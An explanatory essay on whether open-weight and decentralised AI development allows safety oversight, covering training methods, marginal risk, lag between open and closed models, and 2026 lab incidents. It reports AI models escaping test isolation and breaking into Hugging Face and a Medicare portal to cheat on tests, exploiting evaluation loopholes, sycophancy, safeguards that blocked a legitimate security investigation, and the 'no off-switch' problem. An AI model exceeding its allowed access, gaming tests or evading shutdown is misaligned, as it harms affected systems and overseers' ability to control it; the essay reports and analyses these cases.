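# Whether decentralised and community-run AI development can support meaningful safety oversight

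## What decentralised development is and what oversight requires

In decentralised AI development, many parties build models by sharing the data, computing power or decisions that a single company would otherwise control. Hospitals can train a diagnostic model together without pooling their patients' records. Volunteers can lend computers to a training run over the internet, and universities and public bodies can build a model as a consortium. Many people also use the term for models that one company builds alone and posts for anyone to download. Supporters see these approaches as a counterweight to the few large firms that dominate the field. They pose a problem for safety because many existing risk protocols work only if the developer can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*,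 a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights through repeated updates. In each update, the model processes a batch of examples, and software measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives a figure of about 235,000 updates for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples, to make a finished model better at some task or more likely to refuse to help with crime. It can also remove those refusals. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough computing power can run the model and fine-tune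 it, which is why so much of the argument is about who holds them.

### Four arrangements

In federated learning, each data holder, such as a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting model updates to a coordinator, who merges them and sends out a new version for the next round. The attraction is access to private data, which many owners cannot or will not pay to centralise, as *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) points out. Federated learning is still partly centralised. Singh, Lu and colleagues object in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* that the coordinator controls access and distribution, although some newer versions let the data holders exchange updates directly.

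Participants in decentralised training contribute computing power. The obstacle used to be connection speed. Epoch AI calculates that sharing every update of DeepSeek v3 at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years. Researchers got round this by having participants exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each participant trains a full copy of the model alone for as many as 500 steps and then sends the others only the net change, or pseudo-gradient. A second calculation merges these changes into a common model, and the next round starts from there. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a training step takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60. Synchronising every 500 steps instead of after every step raises the share of time the chips spend on training from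 6.25 per cent to more than 97 per cent. The method lowers the model's quality somewhat. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5.

Open-weight release concerns access to the finished model, regardless of how its developer trained it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through chatbots and paid programming interfaces, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights published with their training data and code. Most models that people call open source come with only their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family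 of six models, did come with its training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. Outsiders can use the weights to probe what a model does, but they also need the data to trace a bias to its origin or check whether test questions leaked into training.

Community-run and public projects differ from other projects in who governs them. The BigScience collaboration published the weights, data and code of its language model, BLOOM, subject to restrictions on use. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released all of it. It also describes a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. Groups that train models over the internet are often not community-run in this sense. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best-known decentralised AI startups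 had raised about $145 million in venture capital.

These arrangements concern different aspects of a project: where the data are stored, whose computers do the work, who may have the weights, and who makes the decisions. One project can therefore fall under several of them, and it may be decentralised in one respect but quite centralised in another.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Even within training, the vocabulary is unsettled. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the technical literature, counts both "organizational" and "community-driven" training as decentralised. Epoch AI has used the word for a single developer's run across a dozen giant sites, in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Kryś and colleagues propose to keep these cases apart. Distributed training, in their usage, runs across physically distant pools of computers under one central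 coordinator. Decentralised training uses computers that a community provides, with no central coordinating entity. They arrange the possibilities by the number of parties that contribute and the number of places where the computers stand:

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical | Decentralised (INTELLECT-1) |

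The two kinds of training use the same methods but have little else in common, and the difference matters because a decentralised run may have no managers whom a regulator can call. A large company still has one set of managers when it spreads a run over several sites, which it does mainly because no single site can supply enough electricity.

So far, decentralised projects have usually kept some central coordination. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines across several continents, but accepted only approved participants. The later training run described in *Covenant-72B* (2026) was permissionless, meaning open to anyone who met the technical requirements. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote. Their definition describes a goal, and real projects are better classified by how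 much central coordination remains. The grid also leaves out governance. It classifies projects by who supplies the computers, so a public consortium with one supercomputer would fall in the same box as Grok 3.

### Who controls what

A centralised lab is a company that trains a model, keeps its weights and serves it through its own systems. Comparing each case with a centralised lab shows where control moves. The entries give the typical pattern.

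| Arrangement | Data | Training | Release | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised lab | The company | The company | The company, which keeps the weights | The company, through its own service |
| Federated learning | Each data holder | Data holders, under a coordinator | The coordinator | Whoever runs the model, on the coordinator's terms |
| Decentralised training | The project's organisers or the contributors | Contributors, under rules the organisers write | The organisers, often as open weights | Anyone, if the weights are open |
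| Open-weight release by a company | The company | The company | The company, once and irreversibly | Anyone who downloads the weights |
| Community or public consortium | The members | The members, often on public machines | The members, by their own rules | Anyone who downloads the weights, if the members publish them |

The row for companies matters most at present, because they make the strongest open-weight models. On 3 December 2026 the highest-scoring one was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that a publicly available closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Moonshot trained an earlier model in the series, Kimi K2, on a cluster of Nvidia H800 chips (InfoQ, 2025). Even Prime Intellect, which is known for decentralised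 training, ran its larger INTELLECT-3 project centrally. It also managed the clusters on which the company Arcee trained its Trinity models, the largest of which used 2,048 chips (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models of the time. Covenant-72B has since been trained at a larger scale, though its developers compare it with models such as LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023.

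Open release and decentralised training therefore raise different problems. When a company publishes weights, a known developer has chosen the data, could test the model beforehand and decided to release it, and loses control only afterwards. Decentralised training raises questions of control earlier, about who may contribute, who checks the contributions and who could stop the run. It also does not have to produce open weights. Pluralis Research, another startup, splits a model's weights among the participants so that nobody needs to hold all of them, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) concerns joint training and use "without weight materialization", meaning that the complete weights are never assembled in one place.

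The two also differ once a model is in use. Running a large open-weight model for many people still takes specialised chips that mostly sit in data centres, and Kryś and colleagues argue that this gives governments a place to intervene. If a network of peers could both train and run a model, governments might not have such a place.

### What oversight consists of

Overseeing a model means evaluating it, responding when it causes harm, and holding someone accountable for it. Procedures for all three can exist without achieving anything. Oversight becomes meaningful when someone can detect a problem, has the power to act on it, and will face pressure from others if they fail to act.

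For evaluation to count as oversight, people with enough access must examine the model in the form that users will have, early enough for a bad result to change the outcome. Both conditions are more demanding for open weights. Users will have every version that fine-tuning can produce, so a safety score for the original model is weak evidence of how safe those versions are. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own model before release, by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes and editing its weights, because ordinary question-and-answer testing gives only a lower bound on the worst it can do. Timing matters because a developer cannot withdraw weights once others have copied them. An analysis that appears a month after release may be good science and may help people defend themselves, but it comes too late to act as a check on the release.

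Response begins with either a flaw (a condition that could let a model violate a safety policy) or an incident (in which harm, loss or a violation has occurred). It passes if a report reaches someone who can reduce the harm, by repairing the model, blocking a user or removing a copy, and if that step affects a substantial share of actual use. Requiring the removal of every copy would be uninformative, because all open-weight models would fail by definition. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where people run such models: their own machines, general cloud services, and dedicated hosts that know which models they serve. Developers by default see none of this use, but they may be able to arrange some monitoring with the dedicated hosts. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from a hosting platform, where people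 share and download models, a significant barrier to casual misusers but a weak one against determined people who have kept a copy. Evidence therefore has to show how much of actual use a remedy reaches and how quickly.

Accountability requires an identifiable person or organisation that must answer for the model, and someone outside it, such as a court, regulator or funder, with the power to demand an answer. A developer that publishes a candid account of its mistakes has done something useful, but this is not accountability if it could have stayed silent without consequence. Nor is a licence that bans harmful uses if nobody enforces it. This is the least settled of the three functions. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should answer when somebody modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

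Centralised labs have to pass the same tests. Their direct control over their models is a real advantage, but a lab that finds a danger and releases the model anyway has failed at evaluation, as has a volunteer project that never looked. Their control is also incomplete. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used companies' own fine-tuning services to override the safety training of closed models. The tests don't require one organisation to perform all three functions, and the main dispute is whether several organisations can perform them together.

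### Marginal risk

How much oversight a model needs depends on how much harm its release could add to what existing models and tools already make possible. This added risk, called marginal risk, is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. If a model explains how to write a phishing email, but free tools already do that equally well, its marginal risk in that respect is close to zero.

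Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure. An analyst specifies the threat, meaning who would do what with the model, and then estimates two baselines, the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place against it. The analyst then presents evidence that open weights increase the risk, assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. In early 2024, when open models were far weaker, they applied this procedure to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons and scams, and found that most of the research had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. The concept is still more widely accepted than used. Tse and colleagues report in 2026 that most evaluations lack a systematic comparison with such baselines.

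It also has a weakness that grows with the number of releases, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a reviewer accepts any release that adds less than one unit of risk to the current level. Ten successive releases that add 0.9 units each will all pass, and total risk will have risen by nine units. Bengio and colleagues warn of this accumulation, and Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in capabilities has moved the threshold for an acceptable release.

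## The case that oversight needs someone in control

Much of the worry about open and decentralised AI rests on a single argument about control:

1. Some serious harms come to light only after a model's release.
2. Limiting those harms takes monitoring, correction or withdrawal.
3. Only a party that controls the model can monitor, correct or withdraw it.
4. Open release leaves no such party, and neither does running a model on a decentralised network.
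5. Oversight of these models therefore fails when it matters most, after someone has discovered a danger.

Few writers defend the argument in this bare form, but each step has serious supporters. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists what developers permanently give up when they publish weights, including the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model.

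*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Users of an open-weight model can switch off external safety tools, such as filters on its answers, and alter the model itself to remove its safeguards. Copies spread quickly, and nobody can recall them or monitor their use centrally. Models also pass through many contributors, often in several countries, so one person can introduce a hidden flaw and it becomes hard to say who is responsible for the result. Researchers struggle even to find out how people use a model. Casper and colleagues still think openness helps research and spreads power, and they set out 16 technical problems whose solution would make it safer. They do not conclude that developers should keep weights private.

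Casper and colleagues' main example compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that it served to the public. Outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The example shows a difference in the remedies OpenAI had. Casper and colleagues do not allege a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, and the example is not evidence that the open model did more harm.

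Kryś and colleagues apply similar reasoning to decentralised training. They use "shutdownability" to mean the ability to stop training or running a model if people misuse it or if it turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A network of peers that both trains and runs a model would threaten shutdownability, because the participants check one another's work and carry on when any one machine drops out. Such networks are still mostly hypothetical. People who build decentralised AI recognise this as the "no off-switch" problem, but Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution among them.

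### Testing the premises

The first premise is well supported. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Results also depend on how much computing the tester uses. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a Lyptus Research study that measured models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they completed would take a human. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours when allowed two million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and 10.5 hours when allowed ten million. A user with a larger budget may therefore discover abilities that the developer's tests missed.

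A recent example of a capability discovered after release involves GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in August 2026. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model could work out how to attack the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Better testing might have revealed this before release, but testing probably couldn't reveal every such capability.

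The second premise is too strong, because society can limit some harms without acting on the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a business with offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whichever model the attacker used. Bengio and colleagues call this societal resilience, but they found little concrete evidence that most such measures work against AI-related harm, and some, such as tools to detect AI-generated content, are at an early stage. Developers can also take precautions before release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The premise is easier to defend if it claims only that some harms will get past both kinds of protection, and that somebody must then be able to act on the model. The disagreement is over how many harms will get past both.

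The usual answer to the third premise is that control over hardware can replace control over the weights, since running a large model for many people takes data-centre chips. Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte per weight, it would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Because of this need for hardware, Kryś and colleagues do not equate an open release with a large-scale spread of capabilities.

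Regulating hardware works best for harms that need scale, such as a public service that produces abusive images. It works much less well when one successful run is enough. AISI estimated that one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack, using 100 million tokens at the developers' advertised prices, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which are closed models from Anthropic, compared with $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Firefox attack took about $1,000 of computing. A cloud company would not notice such small sums in its ordinary business, so to detect such attacks it would have to know its customers or inspect their work. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that efforts to develop both kinds of check were moving too slowly.

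The hardware barrier also falls over time. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models already run on a personal device. These are weaker than the largest models, but they improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best models within a year or less. If that pattern has held, regulating data centres delays private use of a given capability by about a year but does not prevent it.

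The fourth premise is true of the weights but less true of the people who use them. Z.AI and DeepSeek also sell access to their open models through their own services, where they can monitor customers and correct faults much as a closed lab can. A correction there would help everyone still using the service, but not a person who had moved to a private copy to avoid it or a business that had built the old version into its product and never updated.

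Closed labs can also lose control of their weights through theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Control is also of little use until someone finds the problem. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update, but it had also released it, and outsiders helped show what was wrong with it.

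### Whether the loss of control adds much risk

A critic can accept all four premises and still argue that the loss of control often matters little, because a model that gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere adds little risk, whether or not anyone can withdraw it. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good or bad, but they partly accept this reasoning. They write that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the best models and society can develop adequate defences.

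How much risk an open model adds depends a lot on how well the safeguards of closed models work. If attackers can already get dangerous help from a closed model, an open model that offers the same help six months later adds little. But if the closed model reliably refuses them, the open release gives them the capability that the closed lab had been withholding.

The evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still defeat models' safeguards at a high rate, despite progress. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but never got past those of the protected Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in that result. Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3, had helped to write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI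 Risk Management Framework*, so it was familiar with the risks.

Fasano and colleagues also describe what a developer can do when it controls who uses its model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had made strong capabilities of the same kind available to anyone, including defenders.

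That made GLM-5.3 a test of the marginal-risk reply. More than a month after the release, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, with the leak only accelerating an existing rise in attacks. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software. He also notes that finding a vulnerability is only one step towards causing harm, since an attacker may still have to, for example, get a victim to the right website.

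The evidence from October does little to support either side. Defenders who search for flaws also produce disclosures, so a rise in disclosures is partly a sign of protection. Lambert also does not separate what attackers did with open-weight models from what they did with closed ones, and marginal risk is supposed to measure that difference.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Both arguments depend on how long a capability exists only in closed models. Researchers usually measure this by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it.

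AISI did this for hacking ability in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI thinks its methods slightly underestimated the open models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, though well below the best closed American models.

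The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported where GLM-5.3 stood on the cybersecurity version. GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In May, Epoch AI had found a shorter average lag for general ability. Mozilla found a similar lag using data on the length of tasks that models can complete, as did Raschka using a separate index of general performance.

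| Source | Date | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best model |

These figures come from different tests and do not form a trend. They also depend on the date of measurement, because the lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open model appears. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, so open models have not been catching up steadily in general ability. The gap in cyber ability did narrow, from the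 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap between open models and the strongest existing models is therefore probably larger than in his figures.

### Why a short lag leaves little time to prepare

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders who have the best closed models can look for weaknesses and fix them before attackers get equally capable models without the safeguards. If the lag were five years, the case for having someone in control would be much less urgent, because society could adapt to each new capability before it became available outside anyone's control. A lag of several months leaves far less time to adapt.

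The usable time is shorter still, because somebody first has to recognise the new capability and give defenders access to it. Defenders must then find the flaws, write the fixes and get people to install them. A published fix can itself show attackers where to look before people have installed it, and Ament and colleagues exploited this interval in six recent Firefox releases. Other preparations cannot be completed in a few months. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing the hardware supply chains of AI data centres would probably take years.

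Rapid progress also makes a given lag more serious. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every T months, and open models follow L months behind, closed models can complete tasks 2^(L/T) times as long. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, which gives a ratio of 1.74. The Lyptus study in The Decoder put both numbers at 5.7 months for hacking, so the ratio is 2. If the lag and the doubling time stay constant, so does the ratio, but the tasks that open models can complete still double in length about twice a year. Defences that worked against last year's open models may not work against this year's.

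AISI has since observed this pattern. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks had broadly held since July, while openly available capability had risen. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither completed the hardest one.

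A short lag also limits what a closed lab can achieve by holding a model back. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that such capabilities can no longer be kept from malicious users, and he agrees with the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies that organisations should prepare. "Moot" goes too far, given how many vulnerabilities defenders found during their head start with Mythos. But Anthropic's restraint could secure only that head start once another developer released a comparable model.

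A government that wants to preserve control by banning open weights faces the same difficulty. Hedlin accepts that downloaded models have no "kill switch" but still opposes a ban in the United States, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and would remain available. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Hedlin wants the government to promise payment to American developers whose open models meet set performance and safety standards, so that more protection is built into a model before its developer loses control of it.

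## The case that open scrutiny and shared duties can replace central control

Defenders of open and decentralised AI answer the argument about control in two ways. One answer is that openness is a form of oversight, because outsiders can inspect, reproduce and repair what a company would otherwise keep private. The other is that, although a developer loses control when it publishes a model's weights, everyone who handles the model afterwards should share responsibility for oversight. Many defenders give both answers, but the evidence for each is different.

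### Openness as a form of oversight

In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco to discuss safety in open AI. Drawing on that meeting, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that openness allows independent scrutiny, lets many people build safeguards at once, and gives a say to communities that a single company might overlook. They regard safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. For example, a transcription tool that sometimes invents text is far more dangerous in a hospital than in most offices, and the people who build the hospital's software may be better able to catch the fault than the company that trained the model.

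The argument is strongest for research that depends on seeing inside a model, which researchers cannot do when the model returns only text. One of François and colleagues' examples is Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that nobody can read directly. Gemma Scope is a set of sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to rewrite each list as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Some features correspond to things a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers can see which features are active when the model gives a harmful answer, and can test their explanation by turning a feature up or down.

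Open weights have also helped researchers find safeguards that do not work. Developers use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best of these methods, which suggests that the methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Someone who tested only the model's answers could easily have concluded that the safeguard worked.

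Reproduction and repair are harder. Outsiders can repeat a test on a published model, but they cannot repeat its training without the data, which most open releases leave out. François and colleagues compare open models to open-source security tools. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, most specialists believe these tools help defenders more than attackers. The comparison fails in two respects. Paris and Rismani (2025) point out in *When Openness Fails* that people can read source code but not weights. Publishing a model therefore does not expose its faults in the same way. A repair also protects only those who install it.

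Paris and Rismani distinguish between what a developer releases, what people can do with it, and whether the intended benefits follow. They imagine an organisation that publishes a language model for a minority dialect, with its data, code and a permissive licence, so that speakers can adapt it. The release could still fail if the speakers lack the computing power or training to change the model, or do not know that "open source" means they are allowed to. The same applies to scrutiny. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but a university without several terabytes of suitable memory will struggle to study it. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 18 per cent of the 1,411 developers asked about open models said evaluating or comparing them was a challenge, and 26 per cent cited security, privacy or compliance.

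François and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps, including a shortage of safety tests for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound. They also limited their work to accidental harm and misuse by people with little skill, and left detailed study of accountability to others. Their case for openness is persuasive within those limits, but the argument about central control mostly concerns capable attackers and who must answer for the damage.

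### Defence and concentrated power

The Open Secure AI Alliance deals more directly with capable attackers. The chipmaker NVIDIA and a large group of other companies and organisations launched it in July 2026 to find and fix software vulnerabilities with open tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* concedes that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but argues that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Many members, including NVIDIA, have a commercial interest in the spread of open models.

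Their main example was a break-in that month, when AI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, the hosting platform. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and its staff then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events. The technology news site The Stack reports that staff first tried American models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

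The incident is good evidence that an open model can be valuable to defenders when a closed one fails them. Closed labs could also address this problem by approving known defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but defenders would then need a company's permission before an attack began. The incident has little bearing on whether anyone can oversee GLM-5.2 itself, because it concerns the use of an open model for defence.

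If a lab controls access to its model, it decides who else may examine it, how closely, and what they may publish, so the people responsible for oversight depend on the goodwill of the company they oversee. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could assist cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are gaining the power to decide who can work on the most capable systems. He wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with these companies, though he does not conclude that developers should publish everything.

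His emphasis on resources matters because open weights spread power unevenly. Many people can use and change an open model, but only a few companies have the computing power to train the strongest ones, and those companies choose the data and decide what to release. Someone who relies on Moonshot's latest model isn't bound by Anthropic's terms of service but still depends on Moonshot for the next version.

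Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes a narrower point about central control in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). He observes that a lab's power to revoke access comes from its contract with its customers, so it has no effect on people who use other models. This is a fair objection to the idea that closed labs can keep dangerous capabilities from determined attackers, but it is less convincing for ordinary users. The people at risk from the faulty GPT-4o update were OpenAI's own customers, and OpenAI was able to protect them.

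### The centralised labs' record in 2026

Any comparison with central control should be based on how the labs have actually behaved. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with reduced safeguards, on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen, and testing resumed after repairs. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on 20 July the company realised that its own models were responsible.

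Another episode became public only because outsiders investigated. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German programming wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Within days, researchers had identified at least 12 more affected websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

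OpenAI published its first six reports under the new rules later that month, according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. In October it added four reports on incidents involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the company classed two of these incidents as critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

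The Australian government also learned late about an incident that affected it. On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later. It found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that point to further delays within the government.

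Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tests so difficult that the models tried to cheat.

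Outsiders who study such behaviour depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish. The evaluation organisation METR collected 24 incidents from public sources for its database, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's own documents about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, and METR found that this material often gave very little detail. Fortune (2026) reports that when two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, the company refused to answer.

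### Whether the labs' ability to act answers the criticism

Supporters of central control can reply that these companies could at least respond. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its training and tightened its security. It also worked with the security company CrowdStrike, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. No company could have quarantined a model that people had already downloaded. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon, and many of the people who then run them will have no security team to notice when something goes wrong.

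The reply is right about response, but central control helped only after somebody had noticed the problem, and the labs were slow to notice. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems before OpenAI did. Central control also did not ensure that the affected people heard about the problem promptly, as the Medicare case shows. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI failed to act on early warnings but eventually met the response test for meaningful oversight. Its record on accountability was poor.

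Publishing the weights would not necessarily have prevented these failures. Most of the misconduct happened during a company's internal training and testing, which developers of open-weight models also do in private before a release. The outsiders who uncovered the wiki episode used the site's edit history and did not need the weights. Published training logs might have exposed such behaviour earlier, but few projects publish them. The incidents therefore support independent investigation and mandatory disclosure more than open weights. They also cannot show that closed labs cause more harm than users of open models, because nobody keeps a comparable record of what happens on private machines.

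### Dividing the duties among those who handle a model

If neither open weights nor a lab's good intentions are enough, each organisation that handles a model could take on a share of the safety work. Concordia AI and Z.AI set out a detailed version of this approach in their 2026 framework for open-weight models. They adapted an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, replacing each step that relied on the developer controlling access to the model with one that would still work after release. The new framework applies only to open models close to the best available. It covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control over AI systems, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.

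An assessment begins with four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where and under what supervision people will run the model. A bank with its own compliance staff is a different environment from an anonymous server.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do to make a harmful outcome possible. For an open model, this means what a well-funded team could get out of it by fine-tuning.
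- **Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

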